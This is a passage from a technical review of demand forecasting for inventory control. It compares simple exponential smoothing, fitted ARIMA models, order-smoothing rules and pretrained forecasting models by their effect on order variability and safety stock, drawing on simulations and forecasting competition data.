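Chen and colleagues show that the formula is a lower bound if the retailer also re-estimates its safety stock every period, since those revisions change its orders too. In their simulations, the bound is close to the true value. Their model allows negative orders, so it assumes that the retailer can return unwanted stock free of charge. For an item with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the order would be negative in about one period in 300 with α = 0.2 and L = 4.

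A moving average amplifies order variance less than the SES forecast with the same MSFE. For an M-period average, the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 1 + 2L/M + 2L²/M², or 2.3 for the 9-week average that matches α = 0.2. The 9-week average gives the latest demand a weight of 1/9, compared with 1/5 in SES, so one unusual week changes the order less.

### Rules that always amplify

SES amplifies orders for every kind of stationary demand. In the long run the variance of the forecast is constant, although each period adds α × error to it. This is possible only if the covariance between forecast and error is −α/2 times the MSFE. Demand is forecast plus error, so its covariance with the error is (1 − α/2) × MSFE. Putting this into the formula for the order gives

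order variance = demand variance + αL(2 − α + αL) × one-step MSFE

The last term is always positive. For α = 0.2 and L = 4, it is 2.08 times the MSFE.

Li, Disney and Gaalman (2014), in *Avoiding the bullwhip effect using Damped Trend forecasting*, prove that under the order-up-to rule, naive forecasts, SES and Holt's method never shrink a demand cycle of any length. Orders therefore vary more than demand for every demand pattern, stationary or not, and for every delivery time. Holt's method also passes on more of each demand surprise than SES. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and L = 4, a shock of 10 units raises the order by 20 units under Holt's method and 18 under SES, because with Holt's method the retailer also projects a steeper trend over the next four periods.

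Damped-trend forecasts, in which the projected trend fades over time, still amplify when their constants are in the usual range of 0 to 1, but Li and colleagues found exceptions outside it. With smoothing constants of 0.14 and a damping constant of 1.1, which makes the trend grow instead of fade, the ratio was 0.98 for demand that followed a single very slow wave. On 128 days of a British supermarket chain's demand for a household product, the ratio was 0.77 with a setting much further outside the range, where two of the three constants were larger than 5 in absolute value. About a fifth of the settings they tried in this region avoided amplification, and few forecasting packages offer them. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, cites later research showing that damped-trend forecasts are equivalent to a rule under which the retailer corrects only part of its stock shortfall each period. The unusual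 constants therefore amount to smoothing the orders themselves.

### What the supplier has to cover

A higher order variance means more safety stock for the supplier only to the extent that the supplier can't predict the orders, as with any other demand. Predictable swings may still add other costs, such as extra production capacity and overtime.

Hsieh and colleagues assume a supplier that forecasts optimally and sees only the retailer's orders. If the retailer uses SES, the supplier can recover every demand shock from those orders. A demand shock goes into the order once as demand and αL times as forecast revision, so

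supplier's one-step error = (1 + αL) × retailer's demand shock

With α = 0.2 and L = 4, the factor is 1.8. For i.i.d. demand, the supplier needs 80% more safety stock than if the retailer forecast with the mean, while the retailer needs only 20% more. If the supplier also forecasts with SES at α = 0.2 instead of optimally, the factor rises to about 1.95.

These figures apply to a supplier that has to cover one period of orders. The excess is smaller over a longer interval, because a retailer that raises its forecast after a week of high demand later lowers it and orders less. For a supplier that has to cover four periods, the excess is 60% instead of 80%.

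### When the retailer switches to the optimal forecast

With AR(1) demand, a retailer that forecasts optimally orders enough to replace the latest shock and to cover the extra demand that it now expects over the next L periods. The supplier's one-step error is therefore the shock times

1 + φ + φ² + … + φᴸ

The table compares this with SES for L = 4 and α = 0.2. The last two columns give the change in the supplier's safety stock when the retailer switches from SES to the optimal forecast, for a supplier that must cover one or four periods of orders.

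| φ | Order variance ratio, SES | Order variance ratio, optimal | Supplier's error / shock, SES | Supplier's error / shock, optimal | Change, one period | Change, four periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.48 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.69 | −62% | −44% |
| 0 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | −44% | −37% |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 2.82 | 1.80 | 1.94 | +8% | −22% |
| 0.8 | 2.28 | 4.18 | 1.80 | 3.36 | +87% | +8% |

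At φ = 0.5, the switch makes the orders less variable but harder to predict one period ahead. The supplier would seem better off by the bullwhip ratio, but its safety stock would rise.

Hsieh and colleagues find that the supplier always gains from the switch when φ is below α. For one period of orders, this follows from the formulas, because the supplier gains if φ + φ² + … + φᴸ is less than αL. If φ is between 0 and α, every term in the sum is below α, and if φ is negative, the sum is negative. For L greater than 1, the supplier also gains for some values of φ above α, up to about 0.46 in the example.

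When φ is high, the supplier may prefer a retailer that smooths. A retailer that forecasts optimally recognizes that a surge will last and orders for all of it immediately. A retailer that uses SES with a low α raises its forecast gradually, so it spreads the extra orders over several weeks. Once the supplier has seen the first of these orders, it can predict the rest, which helps if it only has to cover next week's orders. It helps less, or not at all, if the supplier has to cover several weeks, because the delayed orders then arrive within its own protection interval. Hsieh and colleagues also find that the supplier loses in fewer cases as its lead time grows.

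The two firms together may gain even when the supplier loses. For the cough medicine, with φ = 0.6 and L = 4, the switch lowers the retailer's safety stock for 95% service from 53.3 to 45.8 units but raises the supplier's stock for one period of orders from 23.7 to 30.3 units. The total falls by about 1%, so the firms have very little gain to share.

The largest gains in the paper occur only under narrow conditions. Hsieh and colleagues report that the supplier's expected cost can be more than 100 times as high when the retailer uses SES, with α = 0.3 and a supplier that covers one period. If L = 1 for the retailer too, the formulas give a ratio of 1.3/(1 + φ), which exceeds 100 only when φ is below about −0.987. The retailer also has to share its demand shocks. When φ is below −0.5, its orders depend more on last week's demand than on this week's, and the supplier can't recover the latest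 shock from them, just as the snack shop couldn't count its new customers. Without sharing, the ratio peaks at 2.6 when φ = −0.5 and falls towards 1.3 as φ approaches −1.

### Smoothing the orders instead of the forecast

Smoothing a forecast makes orders more variable than demand, but a retailer can also smooth its orders directly. Caldentey, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains*, study retailers that replace each unit sold over several periods instead of all at once. One of their benchmark policies is called "exponential smoothing", but there the term names an ordering rule:

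order = (1 − θ) × (latest demand + θ × the demand before that + θ² × the one before that + …)

When demand is i.i.d. and L = 1, a retailer that forecasts by SES with α = 0.5 passes on 1.5 times each shock in its next order, while a retailer that orders by the rule above with θ = 0.5 passes on half of it. Both retailers need 15% more safety stock than the minimum, but the first one's supplier needs three times as much safety stock as the second one's.

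In *binomial smoothing*, the retailer spreads the replacement over q + 1 periods, with weights equal to the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2, …, q heads in q fair coin tosses. For q = 2 the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The table compares ordering rules for i.i.d. demand when both firms must cover one period. All figures are relative to a retailer that orders exactly its latest demand.

| Ordering rule | Order variance | Supplier's safety stock | Retailer's safety stock |
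|---|---|---|---|
| Latest demand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the last six demands | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.59 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Binomial, q = 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| Binomial, q = 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.70 |

The six-period average gives the least variable orders, but the supplier needs about five times as much safety stock as under the binomial rule with q = 5. Both rules spread the response to demand over six periods, but the binomial rule gives this period's demand a weight of only 1/32, and the supplier can work out the rest of the order from earlier ones. Caldentey and colleagues prove that for any fixed q, no other rule of the same length gives the supplier a smaller forecast error. They therefore recommend the ratio of the forecast error variance of orders to that of demand, instead of the bullwhip ratio, which divides the variance of orders by the variance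 of demand. Arief reports that Saoud and co-authors proposed the same ratio and found that it tracks inventory costs more closely than the bullwhip ratio.

Smoothing that helps the supplier makes the retailer's own stock swing more, because the retailer replaces sold units late. Caldentey and colleagues prove that, whatever rule the retailer uses, these swings grow without limit as its orders approach perfect predictability. Boute and Lambrecht warn that smoother orders can mean poorer service for customers.

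The benefit of smoothing orders depends on whose stock costs more. If safety stock costs the same at both firms, the binomial rule with q = 2 reduces the total by 24% compared with ordering the latest demand, and comes within about 1% of the best possible rule. If the retailer's stock counts five times as much as the supplier's, ordering the latest demand is already within 2% of the best. With a weight of 0.01 on the retailer's stock, the best exponential ordering rule costs 3.2 times the minimum and the best binomial rule 1.08 times. A retailer has little reason to hold 27% more safety stock for its supplier's benefit unless the supplier shares the saving, for example through a lower price.

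The supplier also has to forecast well to get the benefit, so it must know or estimate the retailer's weights and have a long record of orders. With q = 2 and a year of weekly orders, its root MSFE is still about 4% above the long-run value, and with q = 5 it is about 24% above.

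## Simple rules against fitted models on real demand

The optimal predictor uses the true values of μ and φ, so it is only a benchmark. A planner who wants to improve on SES has to choose a model type, estimate its coefficients from a limited sales history, and hope that demand keeps behaving as it did. Each step adds forecast error, so the planner is choosing between SES and a fitted model that also falls short of the optimal predictor.

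Some researchers hold that simple rules are robust and cost little. Others hold that they cost a great deal, and Hsieh and colleagues calculated the highest figure, a tenfold cost.

### The cost of estimating coefficients

Suppose that demand really is AR(1) and a planner fits an AR(1) model to the last n periods. An error in the estimate of μ enters the forecast with a weight of 1 − φ. The estimate has a variance of about v/((1 − φ)²n), so it adds v/n to the MSFE. An error in the estimate of φ enters the forecast multiplied by the latest deviation from the mean. The estimate has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/n and the deviation has a mean square of v/(1 − φ²), so this adds another v/n. Every further coefficient costs about the same, which explains the approximation given earlier:

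**inflation of a fitted model ≈ 1 + p/n**

for p coefficients and n periods. It is rough when n is small or φ is close to 1.

With 24 months of data, SES with α = 0.1 beats a fitted AR(1) model when φ is between about −0.13 and 0.24, even though the fitted model has exactly the right form. The fitted model's inflation is about 1.08. SES with α = 0.2 has an inflation of at least 1.097 on AR(1) demand, so the fitted model beats it for every φ. With only 12 months of data, the fitted model's inflation is 1.167, and SES with α = 0.2 does better when φ is between about −0.15 and 0.40.

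A plain average of the whole history is a tougher competitor. Its MSFE is about 1 + 1/n times the variance of demand, so the fitted AR(1) model beats it only if

φ² > 1/(n + 2)

Autocorrelation is worth modelling only if φ is above 0.20 or below −0.20 with 24 periods of history, or above 0.10 or below −0.10 with 100 periods. The usual significance test is stricter, requiring an estimated autocorrelation of about 2/√n, or 0.4 with 24 periods. A planner who models autocorrelation only when it is statistically significant will therefore ignore some that is worth modelling, but this adds little safety stock. If φ = 0.3 with 24 periods, the plain average needs about 3% more safety stock than the fitted model.

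### The cost of choosing the wrong model

The approximation assumes that the planner knows which model to fit. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested methods that lack this knowledge. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, one of them AR(1) with φ = 0.7, and compared forecasts for the next 12 periods. One method, AutoARIMA, chooses the form of an ARIMA model and then estimates its coefficients. On three nonseasonal processes with 24 observations, its average absolute error was 10% to 14% larger than that of a model with the correct form and estimated coefficients. Estimating two coefficients from 24 observations raises the one-step root MSFE by only about 4%, so at this length choosing the form probably adds more error than estimating the coefficients.

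In a 2005 review, Gardner describes a similar experiment by Rob Hyndman, who simulated series for which SES is optimal. A program then chose among several ARIMA models, including the correct one. Because it sometimes chose wrongly, its MSFE was significantly larger than that of SES, and the problem got worse when the errors weren't normal. A shorter list of candidates leaves fewer chances to choose wrongly. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) argues that forecasters don't need the large modern families of exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, and that a small, well-chosen subset performs well and saves large retailers computing costs.

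Demand can also change after the planner has fitted the model. Suppose an item has φ = 0.3 and its mean jumps from 100 to 120. A model that still uses the old mean forecasts 14 units too low on average until somebody refits it. SES with α = 0.2 starts out 20 units too low but closes about half the gap within three weeks. According to Gardner's review, Bossons showed in 1966 that SES is generally insensitive to a wrong model, especially when the forecaster wrongly believes that demand is stationary.

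### A military distribution system

These calculations and simulations use artificial demand, but Gardner (1990), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System*, tested forecasting rules on the records of a military distribution system with about 50,000 items and eleven supply centers. The test covered 5,661 items that accounted for more than 80% of customer requests. A simulation replayed nine years of daily operations, using actual customer demands on the days they occurred and delivery times drawn from past experience. Gardner measured service as the average number of days customers waited for out-of-stock goods.

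The histories were short, averaging 24 quarters, and only 12% of the items had a significant autocorrelation at lag 1. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual 5% test level. Gardner therefore ruled out ARIMA models and compared the naive forecast, SES, a linear trend and a damped trend. Each rule used the same constants for every item, with α = 0.2 for SES. Gardner chose the constants on a sample of 1,000 items to give the shortest delays for a given investment.

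With $420 million invested in stock, customers waited an average of 41 days under the naive forecast, 32 under SES and 26 under the damped trend. The linear trend did worse than SES because it projected further growth after a sudden jump in demand. The damped trend needed about $390 million, or 7% less, to match the 32-day wait under SES.

That percentage understates the effect on safety stock because the investment also includes the ordinary stock that arrives with each order. Gardner reports that ordinary stock makes up almost all of the investment when the total is about $375 million. If ordinary stock stays at about the same dollar amount when investment is higher, the $30 million saving is most of the safety stock that SES required. The simulation study cost at most $150,000.

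The loss from SES in this system came mainly from trends and sudden jumps in demand, rather than from the noise that SES adds to a stable demand series. Procurement took four to eight quarters, and SES forecasts the same demand for every one of them. Many of the expensive items had trends, so their lead-time forecasts were biased. SES also lagged behind sudden jumps. The winning rule was simple too. It is similar to SES but has one more term, and it used the same constants for all 5,661 items.

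### Stock, service and order variance on the M3 data

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, test many forecasting methods on the same large collection of series. In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019) judged forecasts for the 334 monthly industry series from the third competition, M3, by their effect on inventory. They simulated an order-up-to policy with lead times of 1 to 12 months and service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. Each method began with 36 months of data and produced new forecasts every month. They set safety stock from the standard deviation of past errors over the whole lead time, not from the one-step error.

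Their combined score uses the holding cost, the inverse of the service level, and the variance of orders. They divided each by its average across the methods and took the root mean square of the three. A lower score is better. The table also gives the MASE, which is the average absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast. The last column is a rough calculation of the safety stock for a 12-month lead time, from the variance of the lead-time errors that Petropoulos and colleagues report.

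| Method | Combined score | MASE | Safety stock compared with SES, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPA | 0.930 | 0.832 | −6% |
| Theta | 0.952 | 0.862 | +8% |
| Average of ETS and AutoARIMA | 0.962 | 0.827 | +4% |
| SES | 0.976 | 0.865 | |
| Average of SES, Holt and damped trend | 0.980 | 0.884 | +11% |
| Damped trend | 0.986 | 0.883 | +10% |
| ETS | 0.991 | 0.851 | +10% |
| AutoARIMA | 1.004 | 0.880 | +2% |
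| Holt | 1.134 | 0.961 | +37% |
| Holt-Winters | 1.183 | 0.960 | +30% |
| Naive | 1.819 | 0.945 | +16% |

ETS is a program that picks an exponential smoothing method for each series. MAPA applies exponential smoothing to monthly, two-monthly, quarterly and longer totals of the same series and combines the results. The Theta method is equivalent to SES with a fixed drift.

Only MAPA was significantly better than SES, and the methods from Theta to AutoARIMA did not differ significantly from one another. Holt, Holt-Winters and the naive forecast were significantly worse than all the others. In this study, the fully automatic model-fitting programs did no better than SES, but the choice between simple rules mattered a lot. The naive forecast scored worst mainly because its orders varied so much. At a 12-month lead time, the variance of its monthly forecast revisions was 88 times the variance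 of demand, compared with 23 times for SES and 11 times for MAPA.

Two choices in this comparison helped SES. Where a test found a seasonal pattern, Petropoulos and colleagues removed it before forecasting and restored it afterwards. They also fitted α to each series by minimizing the one-step squared error, whereas many firms use one standard value. Every method fell short of its service targets, most of all at a lead time of three months. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the skewed distribution of the errors.

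Of the eleven methods, SES ranked second or tied for second on series without a trend, whether or not they were seasonal, but seventh or eighth on series with a trend. This fits Gardner's finding that SES performs poorly on trends when lead times are long.

### How many items follow the model for which SES is optimal

Petropoulos and colleagues used the ETS program to select the best exponential smoothing model for the first five years of each of the 334 series. It selected a model with neither trend nor seasonality for 110 of them (33%). Muth's model has this form, with a level that changes randomly over time. The program selected a model with seasonality but no trend for another 122 series, so SES would suit these after seasonal adjustment.

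The count of 110 is probably too high. The program could choose only among exponential smoothing models, so it had to put stationary AR(1) series into one of these categories too. The category also includes series with an almost constant level, for which the best α is close to zero.

The size of the SES errors is further evidence that the level of these series moves. If demand were i.i.d., the variance of the SES errors over 12 months with α = 0.2 would be 28 times the variance of monthly demand. Petropoulos and colleagues measured a ratio of 81. One would expect errors that large if the level often shifts and stays at its new value.

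Industry totals may not resemble individual products, though. According to Gardner's review, Rosanna and Seater found that economic series often look like Muth's model after being summed or averaged over time. Aggregation destroys information about the original process, so the resemblance is an artifact. Gardner warns that the same can happen with company data. SES may therefore suit a firm's monthly or quarterly totals better than its daily sales.

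Demand for individual items is often much more erratic. In the military system, about 78% of the items had at least one quarter with no demand, and about half had four such quarters in a row. In a random sample of 100 items, 92 had at least one outlier, many of them five or six times the previous level of demand. For the spare parts in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, 70% of the monthly demand figures are zero, and 89.7% of the items are intermittent or lumpy, meaning that demand is infrequent and, for lumpy items, also varies widely in size. Few such items can follow Muth's model closely. If SES does well on them, the more likely reason is that there is too little data to fit a more elaborate model well.

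### Forecasting competitions

Much of the support for the robustness argument came from forecasting competitions. In the first M competition and in M3, published in 2000, simple methods such as exponential smoothing forecast at least as well as more complex ones. The Theta method, a form of SES with drift, won M3.

Gardner's review compares applying a damped trend to every series in these data with using a statistical criterion to choose the best exponential smoothing model for each. Choosing a model for each series made the forecasts slightly worse overall. On the 1,001 series of the first competition, the average percentage error was 16.2% with the damped trend and 17.6% with the individual choice. On the M3 series, the damped trend was better for annual data (17.2% against 18.5%) and quarterly data (9.3% against 9.9%), and the two were level for monthly data.

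More complex methods had caught up by the fourth competition, M4. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winning entry, which still relied partly on exponential smoothing. Ebrahim and colleagues rescored the leading entries on 1,000 of the monthly series, using an error measure on which a naive forecast that allows for seasonality scores 1. An M4 benchmark, the average of SES, Holt's method and a damped trend, scored 0.911. Smyl's entry scored 0.848, and the best entry on these series scored 0.831, an error about 9% smaller than the benchmark's.

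The fifth competition, M5, used 42,840 series of sales from ten Walmart stores in three US states, ranging from single products to the total of all ten stores. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports that only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, an automatically chosen form of exponential smoothing. This figure, often quoted in favor of simple methods, shows how hard it is for a typical team to improve on exponential smoothing. A firm would also want to know how much the best available method gains, which the figure doesn't measure.

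Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, used the M5 data to study holding, ordering and lost-sales costs. They caution that the link between accuracy and inventory performance may often be weak, and that it depends on the product, the inventory policy and the costs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, machine-learning models, and neural networks in particular, consistently lowered inventory cost and improved service in a simulation on one group of food products from the M5 data. However, the classical methods in that comparison were the naive forecast, Holt-Winters and ARIMA. Two of these were among the three worst methods in the study by Petropoulos and colleagues, so the savings may be a poor guide to the benefit of replacing a well-tuned SES.

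### Pretrained forecasting models

A *pretrained forecasting model*, or time-series foundation model, is a large neural network trained on many different series. A firm can apply it to a new item without fitting anything, which avoids the problems of estimating coefficients and choosing a model.

Ebrahim and colleagues tested five pretrained models, mainly TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. On AR(1) demand with φ = 0.7, TimesFM-3 was at least as accurate as AutoARIMA at every length of history from 24 to 200 periods, so it avoids some of the error that comes from choosing a model. But with 24 periods, its error was 5% larger than that of an AR(1) model with estimated coefficients, so a planner who knew the correct form would do better. On a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four years of monthly data, AutoARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

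On real monthly series from M4, TimesFM-3 had an error about 4% smaller than automatically chosen exponential smoothing, and it was more accurate on 54% of the series. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the histories to the last 24 months, the advantage grew to about 7%. The M4 data are public, so they can't rule out that the model was trained on some of these series. They therefore also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after its documented training data end. On those series, AutoARIMA had the smallest average error, and TimesFM-3 did not differ significantly from the classical methods. The license for TimesFM-3's weights forbids commercial use.

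For irregular demand, the usual accuracy measures can be badly misleading. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated an item that sells in only 30% of periods. Forecasting zero in every period gave the smallest average absolute error, because the median minimizes absolute error and the median of such demand is zero. TimesFM-3 gives the median as its point forecast, so it did well on this measure, but a firm that stocked to that forecast would have run out persistently. Using the average of the model's nine forecast percentiles instead removed nearly all the bias and made its root mean squared error about the same as that of the historical average. Demand in this simulation was independent over time, so in theory no linear forecast should beat the historical average, and there was no further pattern for the pretrained model to use.

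*Accuracy Is Not Service* compared 38 forecasting methods on spare parts by replaying 20,330 customer orders, with the same safety factor for every method. It counted an order as served only if every part in it was available. The rankings by absolute error and by service had a correlation of −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to give worse service. On a sample of M5 retail items, where sales are much more regular, the correlation was +0.359. The table gives some of the results for spare parts.

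| Method | Orders served in full | Inventory relative to naive |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 54% | 0.37 |
| Weighted moving average | 56% | 0.96 |
| Naive | 63% | 1.00 |
| Croston | 86% | 1.42 |

Croston's method, which smooths order sizes and the time between orders separately, gave good service partly because it forecast too much, which acted as extra safety stock. TimesFM forecast too little, and using it resulted in very little stock. But it allowed almost as many orders to be served as the weighted moving average did, with less than 40% of the inventory, so its forecasts may well be more useful if the firm corrects the bias. When each method had its own cost-minimizing safety factor, the negative correlation shrank to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant.

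A correction of this kind worked for Chronos-2, another pretrained model. The model normally rescales each series around its average, which is close to zero for spare parts. Rescaling around the average of the non-zero months raised the share of periods with fully met demand from 77.5% to 92.0%, against a target of 90%. Absolute error increased by 14%. The average forecast over the lead time rose by about 37%, so some of the improvement came from holding more stock.

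In this benchmark, 38 methods were ranked by accuracy within each of 31 demand patterns. SES had the best average rank, but the differences among the top 28 methods were too small to be significant.

### Testing the two positions on the same item

The evidence so far mixes different items, lead times and smoothing constants. To separate their effects, suppose that demand is AR(1) and the firm has 52 weeks of data. The table gives the extra safety stock that a simple rule needs compared with an AR(1) model fitted to the same data. The "tuned" rule is SES with the best α for each φ and protection interval, or a plain average of the history where the best α is zero. With L = 4, errors in the estimated coefficients affect every week of the protection interval, which raises the fitted model's inflation from 1.04 to between 1.07 and 1.11.

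| φ | α = 0.2, L = 1 | Tuned, L = 1 | α = 0.2, L = 4 | Tuned, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24% | 14% | 27% | 3% |
| 0 | 3% | −1% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 3% | 15% | 9% |

For items with weak autocorrelation that a firm restocks every week, even an untuned SES needs only 3% more safety stock than a fitted model. Over four weeks, the same SES needs 13% to 16% more, but a plain average needs no more than the fitted model. With strong positive autocorrelation, SES needs much more safety stock than a fitted model unless the SES is tuned.

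Most of the large figures in the table therefore come from a poor choice of α, not from the simplicity of the rule. The main exception is negative autocorrelation with one week to cover, where even the tuned rule needs 14% more safety stock because no smoothing constant can make SES forecast a low week after a high one.

The comparison favors the fitted model because its form is exactly right. In practice the planner would also have to choose among models, which carried a penalty of 10% to 14% with 24 observations in the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues. The comparison also favors the tuned rule, because in practice the firm would have to estimate the best α. Finally, it assumes stationary demand, so it leaves out the trends that made SES expensive in the military system, where the lead time was a year or more.

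Fitting programs usually choose the α with the smallest one-step error. For an item with φ = 0.5, that α is 0.5, but over four weeks a plain average gives a better forecast than SES with any α. A planner whose protection interval is several weeks should therefore compare values of α by the error in total demand over those weeks.
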